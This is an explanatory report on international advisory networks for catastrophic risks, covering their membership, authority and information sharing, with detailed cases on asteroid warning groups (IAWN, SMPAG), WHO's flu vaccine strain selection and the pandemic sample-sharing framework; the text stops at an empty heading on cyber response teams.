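# Advisory international networks for catastrophic risks: who belongs, what they do and what authority they have

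## What is an advisory network for catastrophic risks?

An advisory network for catastrophic risks is a standing group of institutions from several countries that plans for disasters too large for any one country and gives governments advice they have no legal duty to follow. Its core members are designated national institutions, which are agencies, laboratories or institutes that governments or an international body name to take part. The World Health Organization (WHO) alone had more than 800 collaborating centres in 80 countries, according to Rhodes and Kemp's *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024). Invited organisations, which may be companies, charities, universities or other international bodies, join some of the activities but usually have no say in decisions. A secretariat of permanent staff calls the meetings and keeps the records. The terms of reference, a founding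 document without the force of a treaty, set out the network's purpose, membership and procedures.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm so large that no single country could absorb or manage it alone. Rhodes and Kemp set a much higher threshold, reserving the term "global catastrophic risk" for anything that could plausibly lead to the loss of 10% or more of the world's population, which today would mean over 800 million people. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, require only that an event be likely to harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of US dollars. COVID-19 easily meets Fisher and Sandberg's threshold, but neither it nor any other event since modern international organisations came into being has come close to killing a tenth of humanity. Every track record therefore comes from smaller disasters, and how the same arrangements would perform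 at the 10% level is largely guesswork.

Preparedness differs from continuity, though planners often confuse the two. Preparedness means the plans, stocks, skills and contacts that exist before an emergency. One example is the central stockpiles of vaccines and treatments for developing countries, part of a framework WHO created after countries stopped sharing influenza samples reliably in 2006 and 2007. Continuity means keeping government, food, energy, communications and other essential services working during and after the catastrophe, which vaccine stockpiles cannot do. For example, if a pandemic kept a third of a power company's control-room staff at home, the company could keep the grid running by bringing in retired operators and lengthening shifts.

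The Towards a Safer World network aimed at both. weADAPT's *TASW Network*, an undated profile, describes about 300 "committed champions" who would share good practice and run simulations to help keep governance, economic systems and critical services running during a pandemic. According to PreventionWeb, its members were individuals rather than organisations, which encouraged candid conversation, and its secretariat was part of the UN's influenza coordination office. This makes it a borderline case under the definition.

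### Four kinds of arrangement

International arrangements for disasters differ widely in what they require of governments. Some only share information. The World Organization of Volcano Observatories links 80 observatories in 33 countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency connects institutions that train people for nuclear emergencies, and its *iNet EPR* says that each state remains responsible for having a working emergency system. An advisory body does more, because its experts reach a shared conclusion and present it to a decision-maker.

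Governments agree on voluntary standards of good practice, and others then examine how well each government meets them. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries. Its *Developing adaptive capacity in crisis management* follows up a 2017 report that called on adhering governments to train their political leaders and stress-test their capacity for novel, large-scale emergencies. The OECD has surveyed governments on such matters, which is less intensive than a full peer review, in which members examine one another's performance and often publish the result.

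| Arrangement | What a government takes on | If it ignores the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Sharing data and experience | Nothing formal follows | World Organization of Volcano Observatories |
| Giving advice | Hearing the conclusions of a common body | It breaks no law | WHO's Emergency Committee |
| Voluntary standards with peer review | Working to an agreed standard and letting others examine its record | It may face published criticism | OECD work on crisis management (surveys, a milder form) |
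| Imposing legal duties | Obeying rules it has accepted, usually by treaty | It breaks international law, whether or not anyone acts on the breach | Chemical Weapons Convention |

Real institutions can fit more than one of these rows. For example, the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a legally binding WHO instrument, provide for WHO's Emergency Committee. States can reject amendments to the regulations, and WHO notes that the 2022 amendments do not apply to the states that rejected them. The 2024 amendments require each state to name a "National IHR Authority" to coordinate the regulations' implementation at home.

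The committee itself only advises. According to a summary by PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, WHO's Director-General picks experts to suit the event and sends them an agenda, the relevant information and any recommendation already under consideration. The experts elect a chair and write a short report after each meeting. Their task is to advise on whether an event amounts to an international public health emergency and on temporary recommendations to states (ASIL Insights, 2024). WHO defines those recommendations as "non-binding advice". So a binding instrument can set up a body whose conclusions do not bind governments, even after the Director-General adopts them.

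Conversely, a duty can be fully binding with almost nothing to support or enforce it. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors because negotiations on a verification system failed in the early 2000s. Rhodes and Kemp found that its support unit had three people. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is equally binding, had inspections, around 500 staff and an annual budget of about €70 million. Rhodes and Kemp read the Paris Agreement on climate change as adding a single new legal obligation to the earlier UN climate convention. Each country must submit a pledge every five years, but it can decide what the pledge contains.

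The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is their example of a treaty that works. It restricts trade in those substances with countries that haven't joined, and it has an enforcement mechanism. Use of the chemicals has fallen, and the ozone hole has begun to shrink. The expert groups that watch for asteroids have no authority over anyone, but their technical work is rated well. A handful of cases cannot settle what makes an institution effective. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, may always have been harder to enforce, because laboratory equipment that serves both vaccines and weapons is hard to police under any treaty. Still, the cases are enough to show that much of an institution's effectiveness depends on its staff, money, inspection rights and the consequences of staying out, and that knowing whether it is binding is little guide to these.

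### What the Cartography study found

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (January 2020) is the widest survey of such institutions. Rhodes and Kemp, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote it for the Global Challenges Foundation to find out which catastrophic dangers the world's institutions cover and which they don't. They chose eight hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroid impact, climate change, nuclear war, super-volcanic eruption, solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away to cool the planet), disease together with biological and chemical weapons, and risks that nobody has yet identified. They also included two "drivers" that make societies more fragile, inequality and ecological collapse.

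They drew a map of the institutions that deal with each of the hazards and with ecological collapse, but covered inequality only in prose. Political scientists call a group of institutions that deal with the same international problem a regime complex. They counted scientific networks, campaign groups and companies as well as treaties and UN agencies, reasoning that in some areas these provide most of the governance. For each area, they then listed what the institutions cover, where the gaps are and what needs attention.

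The crowded areas were nuclear weapons, climate change, and disease with biological and chemical weapons, but Rhodes and Kemp still found weaknesses in each. They judged that nuclear treaties had cut arsenals, though not to a level likely to rule out a nuclear winter after an all-out war. The climate institutions concentrated on average warming and had no mechanism for responding rapidly to a looming tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. Coverage of disease was wide on paper, but capacity was weak. Rhodes and Kemp cite the Global Health Security Index, which found in 2019 that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic.

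For other risks, the maps showed little governance. Solar geoengineering had no explicit international governance. The researchers found no global organisation with a mandate to manage the risk from super-volcanoes and no standard system of alert levels, although such eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years, far more often than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts, which happen about once in several hundred thousand years. They called the development of AI systems with roughly human-level general ability "ungoverned". The only international rules on cyberwarfare were a non-binding manual that NATO members had endorsed and an agreement among six states. There was no overarching agreement on nitrogen, phosphorus and fresh water, all essential to farming.

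Rhodes and Kemp's study found that no central body had the power to coordinate responses to these risks, or even the job of foreseeing them. Comparing the separate risk areas also shows a gap in planning for the aftermath, which matters more for advisory networks. The institutions for asteroids, nuclear war and volcanoes concentrate on preventing or predicting the event and leave the aftermath to general disaster management. That means chiefly the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the Sendai Framework, a set of non-binding goals for 2015 to 2030. Both concentrate on natural hazards well below the catastrophic scale, so their work does not extend to the aftermath of these events. Yet a large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would do much of the same harm, by cooling the planet, ruining harvests and wrecking infrastructure. One serious plan for failed harvests would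 serve all three, and Rhodes and Kemp call better general preparedness and response an obvious priority.

Rhodes and Kemp see fragmentation as a problem because existing bodies are already short of money, poorer states cannot staff a seat in every forum, and the forums' rules may contradict one another. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) summarises a counterargument from Cihon and colleagues (2020) that competing forums can experiment and adapt where a single body might not. Both points can be right, since competition helps when several forums are working on a problem but not when they have all left it to someone else.

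The study has limits, some of which Rhodes and Kemp state. Its maps are representative, not exhaustive. Its depth also varies, as the nuclear chapter covers bilateral treaties closely, while the chapters on asteroids and volcanoes focus on expert groups. Rhodes and Kemp could not assess how far intelligence agencies share warnings with one another, which might be vital. Their closing chart ranks the gaps by size using judgement, not a scoring formula, and they concede that nobody yet has a firm basis for comparing areas.

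The summary is also more negative than the body in at least one place. It lists asteroid impacts among the areas with more gaps than effective policy, while the detailed section reports good coverage of detection, monitoring and early warning, and weakness only in preparing for an actual impact. The study also maps which institutions have taken on each task, but relies mostly on others' assessments of how well they would perform in a crisis.

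### What has changed since

The map became outdated quickly. It appeared the month WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, and the text still describes the world of 2019, although Rhodes and Kemp republished it as a book chapter in September 2024.

UNDRR has since begun to address the subject that the study found missing from its work. It worked with the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, to produce *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a report on the governance of global and existential catastrophes. The report does not give UNDRR any new powers.

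In health, governments have partly succeeded in moving from advice to obligation. In 2024, WHO's members amended the health regulations, adding a category of "pandemic emergency". In May 2025 they adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement. To reach agreement, they postponed the hardest question, which is how quickly countries must share samples and genetic data of dangerous new pathogens, and how much of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests they get in return. Wealthier states want fast, easy access for their scientists. Poorer states want guarantees first, because vaccines reached them late during COVID-19.

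The eighth round of talks, in September 2026, made little progress, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) noted in early November that states cannot ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they settle its PABS annex. After the ninth round, negotiators promised to finish in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they meet that deadline, ratification will not begin until two years after the agreement was adopted, and any outbreak in the meantime would be handled under the older health regulations, whose recommendations are non-binding.

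Governance has changed the most for AI, which could fairly be called ungoverned in 2019 but not now. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes rapid growth in the number of new and partly overlapping institutions, and an earlier inventory by Geith and co-authors lists more than a hundred. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen of the most prominent arrangements, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU's AI Act, a binding law, scored five. The network of national AI institutes scored three and had the narrowest membership of the fifteen. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and would open to every state, scored one because it had little more than a name, a host city and a purpose.

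A hundred institutions can still be unprepared for an emergency. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) put readiness as of 31 August 2026 at around 40% for emergency response, coordination and recovery after an AI incident, and at about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses. Readiness was below 30% for the tasks closest to those of an advisory network, which are notifying other countries of a risk, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

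## Who belongs to such a network, and who runs it?

Institutions join an advisory network in four ways. A government can name one, an international body can designate one after reviewing its work, an institution can sign a statement of intent, or the existing members can admit it. Many networks combine two of these. Two asteroid networks are good examples because they publish minutes as well as rules, which lets readers compare the written procedure with what members did. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) finds and tracks asteroids and warns of possible impacts. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) works out which space missions could deflect an asteroid or break it up. A UN expert team recommended creating both, and the UN General Assembly endorsed SMPAG in December 2013.

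### Joining, staying and leaving

Governments name candidates for SMPAG, and the existing members must agree by consensus to admit them. Its terms of reference (SMPAG, 2019) open membership to national space agencies and to other governmental or intergovernmental bodies that coordinate and fund space activities, as long as they can carry out a deflection mission or contribute to one. A state with no space agency can designate another space-related body endorsed by its government. Czechia takes part through its Ministry of Transport.

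Canada's application took seven weeks. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 22nd Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2024), the Canadian Space Agency applied in a letter dated 11 December 2023 and presented its relevant work on 31 January 2024, and the members admitted it unanimously at that meeting. Spain joined the same way in 2025, after attending as an observer. India has taken longer because of its own internal procedures. Its space agency said in January 2024 that it would join once it had completed them, and it said so again 21 months later, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

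IAWN's founders wanted to link institutions that were already doing the work, and its *Charter* describes a network open to "a wide spectrum of organizations". An applicant signs the statement of intent and adds a page or less on its staff, equipment and abilities. An observatory that measures asteroid positions also needs a station code from the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for such measurements. IAWN's *Membership* explains that the Steering Committee then votes on the application.

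The Instituto de Astronomía at Mexico's national university, UNAM, signed the standard *Statement of Intent for Participation in the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2025). Signatories agree to pay for their own work, accept the existing division of roles and share all their data freely. They must also check with the recognised data and orbit-computing centres before telling the public about a possible impact. Signing expresses interest but is not binding.

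Joining has since become harder. In February 2026 the Steering Committee finalised guidelines under which applicants should show a "substantial contribution", such as regular, high-quality measurements or peer-reviewed papers, according to IAWN's *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2026). The committee will regularly review signatories' contributions and can make exceptions for recognised experts whose employers don't belong. At the same meeting it closed future observing campaigns to outsiders, because a campaign on the comet 3I/ATLAS had attracted so much interest from non-astronomers.

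WHO's collaborating centres are research institutes, university departments and laboratories that WHO designates, after a review, to carry out agreed work for it. Under WHO's regulations, the Director-General appoints a centre after consulting the national government, and the institution must normally have completed at least two years of joint work with WHO first. An appointment lapses after at most four years unless WHO renews it, and either side can end it early.

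WHO can easily drop a centre that has stopped contributing when its fixed term ends. SMPAG's members can withdraw at any time, but its terms of reference contain no procedure for removing them. Adding one would require consensus in the Steering Committee, where every member has a delegate, so a member that feared expulsion could block the change. IAWN's regular reviews might lead to removals, although the February 2026 guidelines do not set out how.

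| | SMPAG | IAWN | WHO collaborating centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Space agencies and other public bodies able to contribute to a deflection mission | Agencies, observatories, universities, companies and individuals that contribute substantially to asteroid work | Research institutes, university departments and laboratories with a record of work for WHO |
| Who decides | The existing members, by consensus | The Steering Committee, by vote | WHO's Director-General, after consulting the government |
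| How long membership lasts | No fixed term | No fixed term, but regular review | Up to four years, renewable |
| What observers may do | Attend and report on their work, but not decide | Three permanent observers join the Steering Committee without a vote | No observer category, since the centres do not meet as a decision-making body |
| Who pays | Each member; the host pays for the meeting | Each signatory | Mainly the centre itself |

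### Sending an agency instead of a foreign ministry

Space agencies fill seats in SMPAG that might otherwise go to diplomats from foreign ministries. Agency staff are better qualified for the work, since the delegates discuss spacecraft instruments, flight paths and launch dates. They also provide continuity. Detlef Koschny, who now chairs SMPAG for the European Space Agency (ESA), and Yoshikawa of the Japanese agency JAXA both gave presentations at the first meeting in February 2014, and SMPAG's *Documents and presentations* lists both again at the 26th, in February 2026. Diplomats usually change posts every few years, so few foreign ministries could supply someone with twelve years' experience of asteroid planning.

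An agency has much less power to commit its state. *Scope, objectives and first results of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (Drolshagen, Kofler and Koschny, 2021) describes SMPAG as a technical and scientific group with a political "touch" that presents options to decision-makers but can't decide. An agency's delegate can say what spacecraft the agency could build and how long the work would take, but can't promise that the government will pay for a launch, accept liability if the deflection goes wrong or permit the use of a nuclear device.

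SMPAG's terms of reference create no obligation to cooperate, and members must negotiate any joint project separately. If a real threat appeared, SMPAG would present its proposals to the governments that would have to fund the missions, and explaining the options to people who had not been in the discussions could take weeks or months. An agency that has already briefed its ministers and lawyers would lose less time, but it isn't clear that many have. By October 2025, ten of SMPAG's twenty members, including China, Russia, Japan and Canada, had appointed nobody to its legal working group, which studies questions such as liability and the duty to inform other states.

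Sending an agency also has a diplomatic advantage. The Wolf Amendment, a provision in US spending laws since 2011, bars NASA from working bilaterally with China without special clearance, but NASA can meet the China National Space Administration (CNSA) in a multilateral group. Russia's agency Roscosmos and Ukraine's space agency were both on SMPAG's membership list in April 2021 and were still there in 2025, more than three years into the full-scale war. The two countries' foreign ministries seem unlikely to have shared a working group during the war, although the attendance records show that listed members do not always attend meetings.

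### A few capable states or everyone?

In a small network of capable states, members can discuss technical details with people who could act on them, and there are fewer members who might block a consensus. An open network collects more information, and countries that helped prepare its advice may take it more seriously. Asteroid experts use an open network for observation and a selective one for missions. This is sensible, because another telescope places almost no burden on the other signatories and may detect an object they missed, while a delegation that cannot help with a mission adds little to planning one.

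IAWN has therefore grown faster than SMPAG. It had 56 signatories in January 2024 and 81 in October 2025, and its current list has 88, ranging from NASA to amateurs with a single observatory. SMPAG grew from 18 members in April 2021 to 20 in October 2025, not counting IAWN, which has a seat by right.

The United States, China and Russia all belong to SMPAG, so its attendance records give some evidence of whether rival powers can work together in such a group. CNSA attended the meetings of January 2024, February 2025 and October 2025, and presented its activities at the last. NASA attended the first two and sent a recording to the third, which fell during a US federal government shutdown. Roscosmos gave a presentation at SMPAG's first meeting in 2014, but neither it nor Ukraine's agency is on the attendance list for any of the three recent meetings. On this evidence, the US and Chinese agencies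 do take part in the same meetings, while Russia's membership has become largely nominal.

When delegations are absent, agreement is easier to reach but less useful. The terms of reference set no quorum, so the delegations present can form a consensus without Roscosmos. When those present agreed on changes to the rules in October 2025, they sensibly invited the absent delegations to comment on the text in writing and left adoption to the next meeting. An approaching asteroid might not leave time for this, and the Russian government could then receive a plan that Roscosmos had never discussed.

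Consensus can fail in a much larger body, such as the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, to which SMPAG reports. The committee's more than one hundred member states could not agree on its report in 2026, although Secure World Foundation noted progress on several subjects at the same session. SMPAG's members admitted Canada and Spain unanimously, but they have a narrower and less divisive agenda and have put off its most contentious item, the nuclear option. According to Drolshagen and colleagues, members considered that option politically sensitive and agreed only to collect published work on it. They were still doing so in October 2025, more than four years after that account.

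Selective membership most disadvantages countries with no qualified institution. In 2025 SMPAG had no member from Africa or South America, and Mexico was the only member from Latin America. The clause on substitute bodies helps a state whose space programme is run by a ministry, but not one without a space programme. WHO has a similar problem. Rhodes and Kemp counted collaborating centres in 80 countries, fewer than half of WHO's 194 member states.

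Such countries can still take part through IAWN, whose signatories include the University of Nariño in Colombia, an observatory in Latvia and an astrophysical institute in Kazakhstan. They also receive official asteroid warnings through the UN. Neither gives them a say in how to deflect an asteroid, even though a partly successful mission could move the point of impact from one country to another. Representation through a regional body might be the best remedy. SMPAG's rules already admit intergovernmental organisations, and ESA holds a seat alongside several of its member states. The African Space Agency, which the African Union inaugurated in 2025, could in principle apply, but it would have to show that it could contribute to a mission.

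### Companies, charities and conflicts of interest

Private organisations helped shape the asteroid networks. SpaceNews reported that the Secure World Foundation, a charity concerned with the sustainable use of space, and the Association of Space Explorers, a society of astronauts, convened a meeting to help the UN team develop its proposal for IAWN. Both are now SMPAG observers, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' web page *SMPAG*.

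Invited organisations usually have no vote, but IAWN has made an exception for 6ROADS, a company that runs telescopes, whose representative holds the Steering Committee seat for small observatories and independent observers. The company's interests seem unlikely to distort IAWN's warnings, because signatories must share their data and several centres independently calculate the chance of an impact.

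Planning a mission carries a greater risk of conflicts of interest. A launch company may know better than any agency how soon a rocket could be ready, and a spacecraft manufacturer may know which design it could adapt in time, but either might also profit from the mission that the group recommends. SMPAG lets members bring outside experts into their delegations, so the group can use their knowledge without making them members. Camilla Colombo of the Politecnico di Milano, for example, has led the group's long-running exercise on behalf of the Italian Space Agency. An industry expert could join in the same way, and the terms of reference, which contain no conflict-of-interest rule, would not require that person to declare any financial interest.

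ESA has a stricter rule for the group of scientists who advise it on the FORUM satellite, which will measure heat leaving the Earth. Their terms of reference (ESA, 2025) bar them from belonging to, advising or consulting for any industrial consortium with an agency study contract for the mission. They receive travel and living costs but normally no fee.

A ban of that kind would be too strict for a network that needs to hear from manufacturers. Recusal is milder, since it only requires people with a stake in a decision to leave before the others discuss it. A launch company could brief delegates on its rockets and answer their questions, then leave before they compared the options. A network can also limit how many outsiders attend. For a UN expert group on space situational awareness (the tracking of objects in orbit), UNOOSA allows at most five outside experts at a meeting and only one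 from each organisation. The group's observers can attend and make submissions but take no part in formal decisions.

Closed sessions protect confidential information and let delegates speak frankly. SMPAG restricted two of its meetings in 2015 to its steering group, and in 2024 it admitted a science journalist only after she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. But closed sessions also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company influenced the advice. Publishing the names of those present, their declared interests and any recusals would let outsiders check for this without revealing trade secrets.

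SMPAG had observers for years without written rules on what they could do. It noticed this in January 2024, when the European Astronomical Society asked to become an observer, and it put off a decision. The *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that, a year later, delegations stressed openness but wanted observers whose work was relevant to space missions. The changes drafted for October 2025 cover both permanent and one-off observers.

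None of these safeguards deals with the members' own interests. SMPAG has recommended a test of asteroid deflection, which corresponds to NASA's DART and ESA's Hera missions, and fast flybys of small bodies, which correspond to missions that ESA and JAXA were preparing. Agencies were thus endorsing their own projects, with no written rule on whether they should step aside. The recommendations may well have been right, and a group that excluded every agency with a mission to promote would have very little expertise left. The need for consensus offers some protection, since an agency with nothing to gain can object, but its delegates may prefer not to if they have a proposal of their own coming up the next year.

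### Chairs, secretariats and unpaid work

SMPAG's chair should "normally rotate" every two years, though members can re-elect the holder. It has hardly rotated in practice. ESA held the chair in April 2021 and from 2023 to 2025, and members unanimously kept it on for 2026 and 2027. The Steering Committee confirms the chair by simple majority but makes all its other decisions by consensus. A delegation that disagrees with a decision can submit its view in writing for the record, so governments can at least see that the experts were divided.

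Keeping ESA in the chair for so long saves finding and training a successor, but it also makes the group depend on ESA's willingness to continue. UNOOSA reduces that dependence by serving as permanent secretariat. The UN's space committee gave it that job in 2016 so that the work would continue whoever was chairing. UNOOSA keeps the records and makes sure that SMPAG reports to the committee every year. The arrangement adds nothing to the UN budget.

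IAWN relies even more on one country, the United States. Under IAWN's *Steering Committee Terms of Reference 2024*, the committee has up to eleven voting members, who serve four-year terms and can serve a second. NASA and ESA each have a reserved seat, and the other nine seats cover areas of work such as orbit calculation and public information. NASA currently provides the coordinating officer, who proposes the agenda, chairs the meetings and oversees the first draft of the minutes.

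Ten of the eleven seats are filled, seven of them by people who work for NASA, ESA or a centre within one of their programmes. All ten members are at US or European institutions, although the committee is supposed to reflect the diversity of the signatories. This is partly because NASA's programme supplies much of the world's asteroid surveying and data processing. This reliance on NASA also means that a cut to one national budget could damage both the network's observations and its administration.

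The vacant seat on IAWN's governing committee is for contact with emergency management organisations. IAWN has people who can calculate where an asteroid will land, but nobody on the committee represents the organisations that would evacuate the area. UN disaster response officials told the February 2026 meeting that technical and emergency specialists needed a common language. The committee wants emergency services to play a larger part in its next joint exercise with SMPAG.

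Both networks depend on unpaid contributions. Each SMPAG member pays its own staff and travel costs, and the host pays for the meeting. This makes the group cheap to run, but it also means nobody is under contract to finish a report. In January 2024 ESA said it expected a dedicated person "soon" for a study matching types of threat to types of mission. The October 2025 minutes contain the same statement. The British agency had no update on its own study at either meeting. The German who wrote the group's research roadmap was looking for a new partner because his NASA counterpart had retired.

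Members can work hard when they have a deadline. From August 2024 they met weekly to prepare advice on an imaginary asteroid for a conference the following May, with different agencies leading six parts of the work. Long studies with no fixed date and work that no agency regards as its own seem to suffer most. The coordinator of SMPAG's legal group was funded through the International Academy of Astronautics and its planetary defence conference. That money ran out in August 2024, and six months later SMPAG's chair was asking members and observers to help replace it.

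## How do members share expertise and sensitive information?

Asteroid observers can publish almost everything they find, since nobody gains much by hiding an orbit. Flu laboratories and cyber response teams have more reason to limit what they share. A virus sample can be worth a lot to a vaccine manufacturer, and details of a software flaw can help an attacker break into computers that still have it. Both groups still share a great deal, but under very different rules.

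### From a swab to a vaccine

WHO uses its Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) to track changes in flu viruses and recommend strains for each season's vaccines. Samples come from patients in more than 130 countries, according to Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). WHO lists seven collaborating centres that analyse the viruses in depth. Two of the centres are in the United States, and the others are in Australia, China, Japan, Russia and the UK. WHO also lists four "essential regulatory laboratories" that help manufacturers turn the viruses into standardised vaccines.

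Subclade K, a variant of the seasonal flu virus A(H3N2), shows how a full cycle works. It emerged in July and August 2025. The cycle begins at a national influenza centre, a government-designated laboratory that tests swabs from patients and sends a selection to a collaborating centre. In the Doherty Institute's *2025 the year that influenza surprised us*, Patrick Reading, who directs the collaborating centre in Melbourne, says Australia was among the first countries to detect subclade K. His centre received 12,180 samples in 2024.

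The collaborating centre sequences the virus's genes to see how it is related to other flu viruses, then tests whether antibodies against the current vaccine virus still recognise it. Technicians get these antibodies from the blood serum of ferrets they have infected with the vaccine virus. Flu viruses make red blood cells clump together, but antibodies that recognise the virus prevent this. The technicians dilute the serum in steps and record the highest dilution that still prevents clumping, so a score of 320 means the serum still worked when diluted 320 times.

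WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) includes the scores. Serum against the H3N2 virus in the 2025–26 northern vaccine scored 320 against that virus but 40 or less against each of six recent subclade K viruses. Serum against a subclade K virus from Darwin scored between 320 and 1,280 against the same six. Laboratories also tested blood from groups of vaccinated children and adults, and in many groups the antibodies were significantly weaker against recent H3N2 viruses.

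About 50 scientists met in Istanbul in February 2026 to choose flu vaccine strains for the next northern winter. A second meeting each September covers the southern hemisphere. Attendance is by invitation. For September 2026, WHO (2026) invited its flu laboratories, a network of experts on animal flu, disease modellers and other specialists.

The experts have to consider both how closely a virus matches those circulating and whether manufacturers can grow it. Many flu vaccines are grown in hens' eggs, and every available egg-grown sample of one spreading influenza B variant had mutations that made it a poorer match. The experts therefore recommended a virus from Tokyo for egg-based vaccines and a better match from Pennsylvania for vaccines made in other ways. For H3N2, they replaced the old strain with subclade K viruses from Darwin.

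WHO announced the strains chosen for the influenza vaccine on 27 February. Manufacturers could then get candidate viruses, and the reagents for measuring a vaccine's strength, from laboratories in Australia, Japan, the UK and the United States. National or regional authorities still had to approve the vaccine's composition. The European Medicines Agency considered WHO's surveillance before setting strains for the EU, according to its *Amended EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition* (2026).

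Vaccine production takes months, so a virus that emerges too late can be left out of a whole season's vaccine. Subclade K emerged after WHO had chosen the strains for the 2025–26 northern winter. It was also too recent for the 2026 southern vaccine, the Canadian flu researcher Danuta Skowronski explained in CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains to be included in fall flu*. The southern hemisphere's next chance came with the recommendations of 25 September 2026, more than a year after the variant emerged. Reading said the existing vaccines still gave meaningful protection.

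### Why manufacturers follow the advice

Companies do not have to use the influenza strains WHO recommends. However, regulators and manufacturers around the world rely on the recommendations to develop, produce and license vaccines, according to WHO's *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2026). A company that preferred another strain would need its own evidence and reagents, and a regulator willing to license a different product. It would also take the blame alone if the strain proved a bad choice. Following WHO's advice is cheaper and less risky for the company, and the advice arrives when factories need it.

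Regulators have another reason to trust WHO's advice, because some of their own laboratories took part in the analysis. They can also judge the advice by how well earlier flu vaccines matched the viruses that circulated. A network that prepares for something as rare as a large asteroid impact cannot build such a record, so it may not match the success of WHO's flu advice.

Some of the flu experts have ties to the companies that use their advice. Four of the nine advisers at the February meeting declared industry funding or other support for their laboratories, some of it for growing possible vaccine viruses in eggs. WHO judged that these interests did not conflict with the meeting's purpose, disclosed them to everyone at the start and published them afterwards.

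### Samples in exchange for vaccines

In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine. H5N1 was killing people in Indonesia, so the country had more reason than most to want a vaccine. It had given the virus away but probably could not have bought enough of the vaccine, because rich countries had already reserved much of the world's manufacturing capacity.

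Other governments and many scientists replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. Without the samples, laboratories could not tell whether the virus was adapting to people or becoming resistant to drugs. Lawyers disagreed about whether the International Health Regulations required a country to share viruses as well as information. Indonesia had a strong case about fairness, but using samples as leverage was dangerous because a pandemic could have begun during the dispute.

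WHO's member states settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers flu viruses that might cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal ones. Two standard contracts, called material transfer agreements, set out who may use the samples and what users must provide in return.

The contract for laboratories inside GISRS lets them share samples with one another and discourages them from claiming patents on the material. Companies and research institutes outside the system sign the other contract with WHO. A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use GISRS also pay an annual contribution.

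The framework is not a treaty, but a signed contract binds the company, so WHO obtained enforceable promises from manufacturers without asking states to accept new legal duties. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, it has signed more than 100 of these outside contracts and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. It has also collected $350 million and supported 86 countries. WHO's *Influenza* explains that most of the money strengthens laboratories and other preparations where they are weak, and a small share is set aside for the next flu pandemic.

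The money has already paid for improvements, but the vaccine promises are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. Eleven per cent would meet little of the need in countries without their own manufacturers. A government could also ban exports from a factory on its territory, whatever the company had promised WHO. The contracts apply only to physical material, and a manufacturer may be able to design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence without receiving a sample.

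In May 2026 PAHO signed an agreement with the manufacturer CSL Seqirus to reserve pandemic flu vaccine for Latin America and the Caribbean, with part of the production in Argentina. The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement would extend a similar exchange to other dangerous pathogens.

### The flu system after the US withdrawal

The United States, WHO's largest funder, announced in January 2025 that it would leave the organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Soon after the announcement, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped sending routine flu data through the usual channels, but according to CIDRAP, it continued to report human infections with new flu viruses.

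WHO pays to ship samples to the collaborating centres, so the loss of US funding reduced the number of shipments in 2025. WHO officials would not tell Michigan Public (2025) how much sharing had fallen. In February 2026 Wenqing Zhang, who heads WHO's work on respiratory threats, said that shipments had dropped but that laboratories had shared more virus samples. This is possible if each parcel held more samples, but outsiders cannot check without the figures. Many richer countries had paid for their own shipping, which let WHO spend its money on samples from poorer ones.

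CDC staff joined the February 2026 meeting by video. Dan Jernigan, a former head of the CDC's centre for emerging diseases, worried that with a weaker US presence, other experts would have less reason to choose viruses circulating in America. Michigan Public reported that this did not happen. The new vaccine covers subclade K, which had caused a surge in the United States, and includes the Pennsylvania virus that the CDC had analysed. In April, WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) still counted US laboratories among the seven centres.

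The system had therefore survived the withdrawal, although Jernigan doubted that it was financially secure. The United States has reasons to stay involved, since the CDC normally receives thousands of samples and about a dozen candidate vaccine viruses through the network. Demetre Daskalakis, a former CDC official, warned that other countries might become wary of sharing data with the United States, which would leave it less prepared for a pandemic.

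### How cyber response teams share warnings

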